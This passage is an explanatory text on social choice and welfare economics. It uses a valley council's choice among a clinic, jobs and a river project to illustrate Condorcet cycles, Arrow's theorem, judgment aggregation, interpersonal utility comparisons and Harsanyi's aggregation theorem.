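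| Sample | Chose the job they expected to make them happier | Expected the sleep job to be happier but chose the money | Expected the money job to be happier but chose the sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Nationally representative sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell University students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. Across all the scenarios, choices matched expected happiness 83% of the time. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. The gap was especially large when students compared following their interests with a more practical career. About 35% expected to be happier following their interests but would choose the practical career, and only 3% did the reverse.

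A person's own expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what they chose, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to predict it. The gap between choices and expected well-being also appears when the choices are real. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?*, surveyed 561 US medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs in those rankings, for example between prestige and other features of a post, differed substantially from those in the students' predictions of their own well-being.

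We can't tell from these studies why people choose something other than what they expect to make them happiest. A student who takes the practical career may want to support her parents, in which case happiness scores leave out something she cares about. Or she may be making a mistake because salaries are easy to compare, and then the scores might be a better guide to what is good for her than her choice is.

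Answers to the job scenario may also reflect disagreement about facts. In the national sample, 81% expected the job with more sleep to make them happier, while the students who expected a difference were almost evenly split. But each person was predicting only their own happiness, and a 20-year-old may cope better with six hours of sleep.

### What people value and what is valuable

Status ranked near the bottom in the two trade-off studies, yet expected status helped predict which jobs and careers people would choose. One explanation is that people asked about status by name report the preferences they would like to have. In the 2025 study, Benjamin and colleagues had respondents rate how likely someone would be to play down wanting each aspect to avoid looking bad. These ratings accounted for 15% of the variation in average weights between aspects, and correcting for them changed the overall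 ranking little. People could still give status a good deal more weight than they admit.

Hypothetical choices may differ from real ones in other ways too. The same paper cites an experiment in which people exaggerated what they would pay for a steak but not the extra they would pay for a better one. This is mildly reassuring, but few people have practice in weighing their children's health against other things. Benjamin and colleagues argued in 2012 that preferences stated in a calm survey may even be a better guide to welfare than behaviour, because they are more considered and may leave out prejudices such as racism. In that case, the survey measures what people endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they pursue.

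Respondents who give the same score may also be answering different questions. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people what they had in mind when they rated their happiness or life satisfaction, including what period they considered and whether they were thinking of their families as well as themselves. The answers varied between social groups and differed from what researchers had assumed.

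Forcing people to choose can also make it look as if they have a settled ranking. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine surveys that ask people how an automated system should make decisions. They point out that someone torn between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother may answer arbitrarily, and they propose letting people report that they are undecided. The 2025 trade-off survey let respondents say that a choice made no sense or that they were indifferent, but it offered no separate answer for someone who thought that two goods were on a par or could not be compared. If that person picked at random, the model would treat the inconsistency as error.

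Even perfect data about preferences would not show what is good for people. A man who has lived in a monastery since childhood might sincerely and consistently say he prefers to stay, but that would not show that staying is good for him. Benjamin and colleagues say that they measure preferences, and they expect these to differ little from well-being in their surveys. Their top result, a very high weight on children's health, gives a reason to doubt this. A parent who would give up almost anything for a child's health may be choosing what is best for the child while becoming much worse off themselves. The weight therefore shows how much parents care about their children's health, but not how much it adds to the parents' own well-being.

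## Can many people's rankings be combined into one?

The valley's residents rank the clinic, the jobs and the river differently, but the council has to make one decision for everyone. It could ask each resident for a ranking and combine the answers into a single ranking for the valley. Social choice theorists call this combined ranking a social ranking, and the procedure for producing it an aggregation rule. An obvious rule is to compare the projects two at a time and let the majority decide each pair.

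### Condorcet's cycle

The valley's three equal groups rank the projects differently. Group 1 puts the clinic first, then jobs, then the river; group 2 puts jobs first, then the river, then the clinic; and group 3 puts the river first, then the clinic, then jobs. Any two groups outvote the third.

| Vote | Winner | Groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or jobs | Clinic | 1 and 3 |
| Jobs or river | Jobs | 1 and 2 |
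| River or clinic | River | 2 and 3 |

Although every resident has a coherent ranking, the majority prefers the clinic to jobs, jobs to the river, and the river to the clinic. These preferences form a cycle, so no option ranks first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

The council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project. But then whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result without changing anyone's mind. If the first vote is between the clinic and jobs, the clinic wins but then loses to the river. If it is between jobs and the river, jobs wins but then loses to the clinic. If it is between the river and the clinic, the river wins but then loses to jobs.

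Unequal groups can produce cycles too, although a cycle among three equal groups might look like a three-way tie that the council could fairly settle by drawing lots. In a late interview in UBS's *Kenneth J. Arrow*, the economist imagined 43 voters who rank three candidates A, B, C, 35 who rank them B, C, A, and 25 who rank them C, A, B. Candidate A has the most first choices and would win an ordinary election. But if B withdrew, C would beat A by 60 to 43. In the other two-way contests, A would beat B by 68 to 35, and B would beat C by 78 to 25.

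It is hard to say how common cycles are. The philosopher Christian List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that if every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent as voters and options were added, and would be probable in large electorates. But real preferences are not random, and even some small systematic departures from randomness make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

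Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular voting rules. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. He later revised the conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the version that is now standard.

Start with a fixed set of options and a finite number of people. Each person ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. The rule must then meet five conditions:

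- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, it comes strictly higher in the social ranking. ("Strictly" rules out ties.)
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail in the social ranking, whatever everyone else prefers.
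- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person compares two options in the same way in two combinations of rankings, the social ranking of those two options is also the same in both.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two. With three or more, majority voting in pairs fails only social ordering, as it does in the valley.

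### A proof

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Goldman sets out a short proof by the economist Amartya Sen that any rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group is decisive over a pair of options if, whenever all its members strictly prefer the first option to the second, the social ranking places the first above the second, whatever everyone else thinks.

1. A group that can win on one pair can win on every pair. Suppose the clinic comes out above jobs whenever everyone in the group prefers the clinic and everyone else prefers jobs. Let the group's members rank the projects clinic, jobs, river. Let everyone else put jobs first and rank the other two projects however they like. The clinic comes out above jobs by assumption, and jobs comes out above the river by weak Pareto, since everyone prefers it. By social ordering, the clinic must then come out above the river.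 We assumed nothing about how people outside the group compare the clinic with the river, and by independence nobody's opinion of jobs can affect that comparison. So the group is decisive for the clinic over the river. Repeating this kind of argument covers all the other pairs.

2. If a decisive group has two or more members, a smaller part of it is also decisive. Divide the group into northerners and southerners, and call everyone else outsiders. Suppose the northerners rank the projects clinic, jobs, river, the southerners river, clinic, jobs, and the outsiders jobs, river, clinic. The northerners and southerners all prefer the clinic to jobs, so the clinic comes out above jobs. Now compare the river with jobs. If the river comes out higher, the southerners have won against everyone else, so by step 1 they are decisive over every pair. If it does not, it must come out below the clinic,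 because the clinic is above jobs. Only the northerners prefer the clinic to the river, so in that case they have won against everyone else and they are decisive.

3. By weak Pareto, everyone together is decisive. Divide everyone into two parts, keep a part that is decisive, and divide again. Because the number of people is finite, this ends with a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The rankings in step 2 are the valley's, with the northerners as group 1, the outsiders as group 2 and the southerners as group 3. Under majority voting, groups 1 and 3 can together put the clinic above jobs, but neither can win alone, and the result is a cycle. A rule that avoids the cycle has to let one of them win alone.

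### Limiting the rankings people may have

Unrestricted domain is too demanding when we know something about people's preferences in advance. Suppose the council has chosen the clinic and only has to decide whether to make it small, medium or large. One household ranks the sizes large, medium, small. A second, worried about the cost, ranks them small, medium, large, and a third ranks them medium, large, small. Medium beats both of the other sizes by two votes to one, and large beats small by the same margin, so majority voting produces a consistent ranking of medium, large, small.

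These preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority votes between pairs of options always give a ranking. This holds even if the voters disagree completely about the best size. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the ranking, but adding one "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking solves this.

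The valley's three projects do not fit on such a line. If they did, nobody would rank the middle one last, but each project is last for one of the groups. Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles: among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The valley's rankings fail this condition too, since each project is ranked first by some people, second by others and last by others. Some theorists hope that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a single line.

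Assuming that people are selfish does little to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow imagined two people sharing ten units of each of two goods, say bread and wine. The first person could receive 5 units of bread and 1 of wine, 4 of bread and 2 of wine, or 3 of each, with the rest going to the second person. No option gives either person more of both goods than another option does. So even if both people care only about their own share, each might rank the three options in any order, and the impossibility result still applies.

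### Accepting less than a full ranking

Another economist, James Buchanan, objected that Arrow was treating a group as if it were a person who could be rational or irrational. Arrow replied in 1963 that a social ranking is useful because it stops the result from depending on the order in which a group considers its options. This is a real danger in the valley. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that preventing it doesn't require a full ranking. It is enough that if one option is strictly above a second, and the second strictly above a third, then the first is strictly above the third, even if ties don't carry over in the same way.

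For example, the council could rank one project above another only when every resident prefers it, and treat all other pairs as tied. The clinic would then tie with the river. Every resident might prefer a clinic with one more nurse to the original clinic, but the better-staffed clinic might still tie with the river. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has the same pattern.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule that allows such ties and meets Arrow's other conditions has an oligarchy. This is a group whose members can place one option above another whenever they all strictly prefer it, and any one of them can stop an option from ranking above one that he or she prefers. If only some residents belong to the oligarchy, the others have no such veto. If everyone belongs, the rule treats people equally but rarely ranks one option above another, and in the valley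 it would declare all three projects tied.

### Dropping weak Pareto or non-dictatorship

Without weak Pareto, a rule could ignore everyone's preferences and always give the same ranking, perhaps one from a sacred text. Arrow called such rules "imposed" and connected them with the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of what people want. Someone who believes in objective goods might accept an imposed ranking, but doesn't have to, since the residents' rankings might be the best evidence of what those goods are.

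Weak Pareto requires ranking one project above another when everyone prefers it, and it is difficult to defend doing the opposite. But List describes a case in which unanimity means little because it rests on a factual mistake. Two men both want to fight a duel, but only because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Sen also showed that weak Pareto can conflict with letting people decide their own private affairs.

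Few people would want to give up non-dictatorship, although Arrow's "dictator" need not have power in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority, in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest to him. He is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows other people. But the example leaves out cases where Zelig disagrees with both other members. Unrestricted domain includes such cases, and a dictator prevails even then, which is much harder to excuse.

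### Looking beyond the two options

Most familiar ways of voting on three or more options violate independence. One is the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three households rank the projects clinic, jobs, river and two rank them jobs, river, clinic. Jobs wins by 7 points to clinic's 6. The two households then move river to last place, so their ranking becomes jobs, clinic, river. Clinic now wins by 8 points to 7, although no household has changed its order of clinic and jobs.

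| | Clinic | Jobs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After the change | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Now the clinic wins by 8 points to 7, though nobody has changed their mind between the clinic and jobs.

This also gives people a reason to be dishonest. Suppose the two households truly prefer jobs, then the clinic, then the river. If they report that ranking, jobs will lose, but if they put the clinic last, jobs will win by 7 to 6. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. But other rules have the same weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that if a rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner and has at least three possible winners, either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

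Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after people have voted. He thought the choice among the surviving candidates should not depend on how people had ranked the dead one. In the valley, jobs wins the first Borda count, but if the river project then became impossible, the clinic would beat jobs by three households to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow's example does not quite fit the condition, because a candidate's death changes only the available options, and the independence condition is about what happens when only people's preferences change.

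The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that "irrelevant" is misleading too. In the US presidential election of 2000, it did not matter whether voters preferred George W. Bush or Al Gore to Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it is not obvious that voters' opinions of him had to be irrelevant to whether the country preferred Gore to Bush. Similarly, the river was a real option for the valley. A household that ranks the clinic below the river may object to the clinic more than a household that ranks it second. Still, the ranking is weak evidence of how strongly they feel. If someone proposed a second river project, households might rank it between jobs and the clinic, which would widen the gap in points between those two even though their feelings about both had not changed.

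Fairness gives a better reason to look beyond the two options. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To know whether either envies the other, we need to know how they would feel about swapping baskets. Suppose we are deciding whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Under independence, we can't use their opinions about a swap, because a swap is not one of the two options. A rule that favours arrangements without envy therefore violates independence. Independence seems the easiest of the five conditions to give up, though some ways of doing so, such as the Borda count, give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

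### Grades instead of rankings

Arrow's rules use only rankings. People could instead grade each option with words such as "excellent", "good", "acceptable", "poor" and "terrible". Suppose one household from each group in the valley gives the following grades.

| | Clinic | Jobs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household in group 1 | Excellent | Acceptable | Poor |
| Household in group 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
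| Household in group 3 | Good | Terrible | Excellent |
| Median grade | Good | Acceptable | Poor |

An option's median is the middle grade when we put all its grades in order. Ranking the projects by their medians puts the clinic first, jobs second and the river last, although the households' rankings form a cycle. With an odd number of people, median grading meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. In particular, the social ranking of two options depends only on the grades of those two.

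The result is not always what a majority would choose. Two of the three households prefer the river to the clinic, but the river comes last and the clinic first. The method also relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by the same grade. If the household in group 2 says "terrible" where its neighbours would say "acceptable", the medians partly reflect differences in word use. The philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely enough, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies. Arrow recognised late in life that his theorem did not cover grading, and said in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting".

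Grades show the order of a person's preferences and roughly where the options stand, but not how much better one option is than another. Measuring how strongly people hold their preferences would avoid the impossibility result only if we could compare that strength between people.

### Several values instead of several people

A single person who accepts value pluralism may face a similar problem. Suppose a resident thinks the clinic is best for health, jobs for income and the river for custom, and her full rankings on these three values match those of the three groups. If she prefers whichever of two projects is better on more values, her preferences will form a cycle. The mathematician Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this explains why people's preferences are sometimes cyclical in experiments.

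The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to weighing values. Voters can change their minds, so a voting rule has to handle many different combinations of rankings. But a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values does not need to handle every possible combination. This seems right, but the resident still needs some way to weigh the three values. If all she has are three rankings that form a cycle, counting them will not tell her how to weigh the values.

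### Combining judgments

Groups also have to combine judgments about what is true. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2008) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract prohibited an action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract prohibit the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
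|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on the premises and apply the law to the results. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The valley's council could face it after agreeing that it should build the clinic if and only if the clinic would reduce illness and the valley could find staff for it.

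List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that Condorcet's cycle is another instance of the problem. In the valley, majorities accept that the clinic is better than jobs and that jobs are better than the river. It follows that the clinic is better than the river, but a majority rejects this.

In 2002 List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved a general result. Suppose a group must judge two basic propositions and also a compound of them, such as "both are true" or "if the first is true, so is the second". Then no aggregation rule can do all of the following:

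- accept every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments, where "complete" means accepting either each proposition or its negation;
- always produce collective judgments that are consistent and complete;
- give everyone equal weight;
- decide each proposition only from people's judgments about that proposition, using the same criterion for every proposition.

A group can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the rest. But it must then agree on which propositions are the premises, and members can change the conclusion by voting dishonestly. Judge 3, who thinks the defendant is not liable, could get that verdict by pretending to believe the defendant did not do it.

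The group could instead accept a proposition only if more than two-thirds of its members do. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member. If the group accepted three propositions that could not all be true, that member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But this rule can leave questions undecided. In the court, exactly two-thirds of the judges support each majority view, so the court would accept neither premise and reach no verdict.

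Combining estimates of quantities runs into the same difficulty. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
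| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Every expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the first two medians gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros instead of 2,900 billion. Multiplying the first two averages gives 3,090 billion instead of 3,016 billion.

Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond medians and averages. When three or more issues are connected in this way, no rule that accepts all consistent individual judgments can meet all five of these conditions. The rule must give consistent results, treat people equally, and be neutral between any two sets of judgments that divide the group. It must settle each issue only from judgments about that issue, and its result must not change when one more person comes to agree with it. The last condition excludes averaging.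 If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises. Dietrich and List also show that a rule must meet the last two conditions to ensure that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their judgments. So groups that want consistent results may have to accept that people can sometimes gain by being dishonest.

When a panel scores countries' overall progress as a weighted sum of health and income, the members' average scores will be consistent if everyone uses the same weights, though a member could still move the result by exaggerating. If members disagree about the weights, as people with different views of a good life probably will, even their averages can be inconsistent.

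Dietrich and List suggest two ways to keep the median's advantages. A group could take medians only for the premises and calculate everything else from them, or it could use medians only when members' judgments follow a suitable pattern, for example when one expert's estimates are higher than another's on every issue. They favour the median partly because it tends to be accurate. In a case from 1907, about 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. The median can be accurate in this way only when there is a fact to estimate. Residents can pool their estimates of how many patients the clinic would treat, but if the clinic and the river are on a par, neither is better, so pooling judgments can't reveal which one is.

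### What Arrow did not show

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that any rule meeting the other conditions will fail to produce a consistent group ranking for some combination of individual rankings. A particular group may never have those rankings, so its votes need not end in a cycle. Arrow wrote in his 1950 paper that "the paradox need not occur", and he described his conditions as "value judgments" that people could question. The political scientist William Riker later used the theorem to attack the idea of a popular will, but his attack requires further argument about which conditions a democracy has to meet.

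In restating his theorem, Arrow wrote that if we exclude interpersonal comparisons of utility, the only satisfactory methods that work for a wide range of preferences are "either imposed or dictatorial". By "utility" he meant roughly how well off people are or how far their preferences are satisfied, and he thought that comparing it between people had no useful meaning. But if the council knew that the clinic would save a child's life and that the road would raise a few incomes slightly, it would have information that Arrow's rules are not allowed to use, and his theorem would not rule out a reasonable ranking.

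Arrow rejected such comparisons and wanted to keep his other conditions, so he concluded that the range of preferences had to be narrower. People's social and ethical norms would have to be "sufficiently similar" to avoid the problem, but people would not have to agree on the best option. The households choosing the size of the clinic all wanted different sizes, but they could still reach a social ranking because their preferences were single-peaked along the same line.

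## Can gains to different people be compared and added?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings, but the council could also ask residents how much they would gain from each project. Suppose a typical member of each group scores these gains, giving 0 to their worst project and 10 to their best.

| | Clinic | Jobs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
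| Group 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 17 | 16 | 14 |

The clinic wins. But each group set its own scale, so a point may be worth more on one scale than on another. If a point means twice as much to group 2 as to the others, the council should double that group's scores. The totals are then 17 for the clinic, 26 for jobs and 18 for the river, so jobs wins. If a point instead means three times as much to group 3, the totals are 31, 16 and 34, and the river wins. Whoever decides how the scales compare can therefore change which option wins, without changing any group's ranking or how large a group thinks one of its own gains is compared with another.

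Letting everyone's scale run from 0 to 10 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone whose life depends on the clinic counts for no more than someone with a mild preference for the road. The result also depends on which projects are available. If the road became impossible and each group reset its scale, groups 2 and 3 would give the river 10 and the clinic 0, while group 1 would do the reverse. The river would beat the clinic by 20 to 10, although nobody had changed their mind about either.

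To add up different people's gains, the council needs a common scale. This requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgments that one person is better off than another or gains more.

### Robbins's challenge

Many English economists of the early twentieth century thought they could justify taxing the rich to help the poor by comparing how much satisfaction each gets from money. They argued that the more income people have, the less they value an extra pound. They concluded that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor increases total satisfaction if production does not fall.

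The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted that each person values extra income less as they get richer, but denied that this shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. He argued that we can settle a disagreement about which of two goods someone prefers by asking them or watching what they choose, but no test can settle whether a person with £1,000 gets more satisfaction than a person with £2,000. Each might claim to be more satisfied, and a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins thought that if someone claimed members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could be indignant but could not prove him wrong.

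The economist W. S. Jevons had raised this worry earlier, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) reproduce. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were the same for every kind of feeling. This is the same problem with scales as in the valley, because multiplying all of a person's scores by a thousand doesn't change their choices.

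Robbins thought people could defend redistribution on ethical grounds or for convenience, but not as a finding of science. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

### Replies to Robbins

We make interpersonal comparisons all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagines deciding which friend to give a Mozart concert ticket he cannot use, and says he would consider who would enjoy it most. He argues that such comparisons are possible because a person's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and on psychological characteristics shaped by genes, education and experience, and the psychological laws connecting these things are the same for everyone. We know these laws only roughly, so our comparisons are often mistaken, especially when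 they involve people from other cultures, but they are still meaningful. On this view, the man who boasts about his caste would have to point to some psychological difference that could explain so much extra satisfaction.

Harsanyi accepts that some comparisons may be impossible to make. If people say they love a kind of abstract art that does nothing for him, he may never know whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks few public decisions depend on such cases. The valley's decision might, if an outsider had to judge how much the river ceremonies mean to group 3.

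In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Sen adds that comparisons need not be about feelings. A very poor person may learn to take pleasure in small things, and we can still see that this person is deprived.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, draws on Francis Edgeworth's nineteenth-century idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest increase a person can notice. These increments could serve as a common unit, though a sceptic could ask why the smallest noticeable increase should be worth the same to everyone.

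These replies make it hard to believe that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless, but they don't show that we can make them precisely. Sen argues that we often don't need to. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without an exact scale for anyone's feelings. Suppose the valley's council is sure only that no group's point is worth more than twice another's. It can't rank the three projects, because in any pair, either project could do more good. But it could reject a proposed statue that the groups scored at 2, 1 and 3. The clinic is 8 points better than the statue for group 1, 4 better for group 3 and only 1 worse for group 2, so it does more good on any scales within that limit. The other two projects also do more good than the statue on any such scales.

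### What comparisons make possible

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result disappears once a rule can use interpersonal comparisons. Scores that can be compared only within each person's own scale are not enough, because Arrow's independence condition lets a rule use only people's scores for the two options it is ranking. If each person's scale can be stretched or shifted freely, a gain of 1 point between those options is equivalent to a gain of 9, so the scores show only which option each person prefers.

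Utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of everyone's well-being, so it requires comparing different people's gains. The maximin rule ranks options by how well off the worst-off person would be, so it requires comparing people's levels of well-being. Suppose a point now means the same for everyone, and the council also learns how well off a member of each group would be overall.

| | Clinic | Jobs | River |
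|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Group 3 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| Sum | 72 | 71 | 69 |
| Lowest level | 12 | 5 | 15 |

Every score in the table is now 30 higher for group 1, 20 higher for group 2 and 5 higher for group 3, so the gains are the same as before. The sums therefore rank the projects in the same order, with the clinic first. But the river is now best under maximin, because group 3 is the worst off whatever the council does, and its score is highest with the river.

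The council might instead know only who would be better off than whom, not by how much. It could then square every number in the table without losing any information, since the order of all nine numbers would stay the same. The river would still be best under maximin. But the sums would become 2,144 for the clinic, 2,221 for jobs and 1,701 for the river, so jobs would overtake the clinic. The council can therefore use sums to rank the options only if it can compare the sizes of people's gains.

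Sen objects that utilitarianism ignores how well-being is distributed. If someone gets less enjoyment from each pound because of a disability, a utilitarian dividing a fixed sum of money would give that person less than others. Maximin avoids this, but it lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to people who would remain better off. Prioritarianism is a compromise that adds up well-being but gives more weight to gains at lower levels. For example, a prioritarian might add the square roots of people's levels of well-being, so that a rise from 4 to 9 counts as much as a rise from 9 to 16.

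The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, if we can compare both levels and gains, only two kinds of rule satisfy Arrow's requirements, a stronger Pareto principle and three further conditions. These conditions are that the rule treats everyone alike, disregards people whom a decision does not affect, and does not always favour the person who will be best off anyway. One kind of rule is utilitarian, except perhaps in breaking ties. The other is a version of maximin that turns to the next-worst-off person when there is a tie, and the choice between the two kinds is an ethical one.

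### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi tried to justify adding by considering risk. His aggregation theorem, which he first presented in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Suppose a member of group 1 thinks that jobs for certain would be as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the clinic and a 40% chance of the river. If we give the clinic a utility of 10 and the river 0, jobs must have a utility of 6. If the person's preferences between lotteries are consistent enough to meet the axioms of expected utility theory, we can give every outcome a utility this way. The person will then prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

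The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better.

It follows that we can represent the social ranking by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

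W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here W is social utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n people, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, give a short proof of one version of the theorem. The basic idea is as follows.

1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so the social ranking must treat them as equally good. Social utility therefore depends only on individual utilities.
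2. Suppose Ana and Ben can have utilities of 10 and 0, which has a social utility of 20, or utilities of 0 and 10, which has a social utility of 10. A coin toss between these outcomes has an expected social utility of 15. It also gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, so an outcome that gives them 5 each for certain must have a social utility of 15 too.
3. The same reasoning applies to lotteries with any other odds. Only a weighted sum always gives mixtures the right value. In this example, the sum is twice Ana's utility plus Ben's.
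4. The weights must be positive, because otherwise a gain for one person that cost nobody anything would not be a social improvement.

Step 2 rules out valuing equality in itself. The coin toss will leave Ana and Ben unequal, while the certain outcome makes them equal. An egalitarian could prefer the certain outcome even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent, and so reject the third premise when there is risk. Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If Ana and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine, it may be equally good for either to receive it, but fairer to toss a coin. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be better than either. These objections are good reasons to doubt that the premises hold in every case, even though each premise looks reasonable at first.

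### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen also objected that the theorem is not about well-being. Suppose a member of group 3 would give up the clinic for a chance of the river only if that chance were at least 70%. The clinic then has a utility of 7 for this person. But the person may just be cautious, and the clinic may add only 40% as much to their well-being as the river would. If group 3's score for the clinic is 4, the sums are 14 for the clinic, 16 for jobs and 14 for the river. Jobs then wins, although the clinic would win with the lottery-based score of 7.

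The economist John Weymark raised a related objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Harsanyi's premises are about which lotteries people prefer, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, we could replace each person's utility U with 2 to the power of U. If the weights are equal, multiplying these new numbers gives the same social ranking as adding the old ones. So Harsanyi's formula may be a sum only because of how he chose to represent people's preferences.

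Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The objection depends on there already being a fact about whether the clinic brings four-tenths or seven-tenths of the river's gain in well-being. Greaves argues that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before modern decision theory, probably did not refer to one exact quantity. People could use it to say that one life was better for someone than another, but not precisely how much better. Harsanyi offered a reasonable way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that understanding. On this view, the dispute is only about what the word means.

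If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was not confused. But the council should not treat the result in favour of the clinic as a discovery about well-being, because another way of making "well-being" precise would have favoured jobs.

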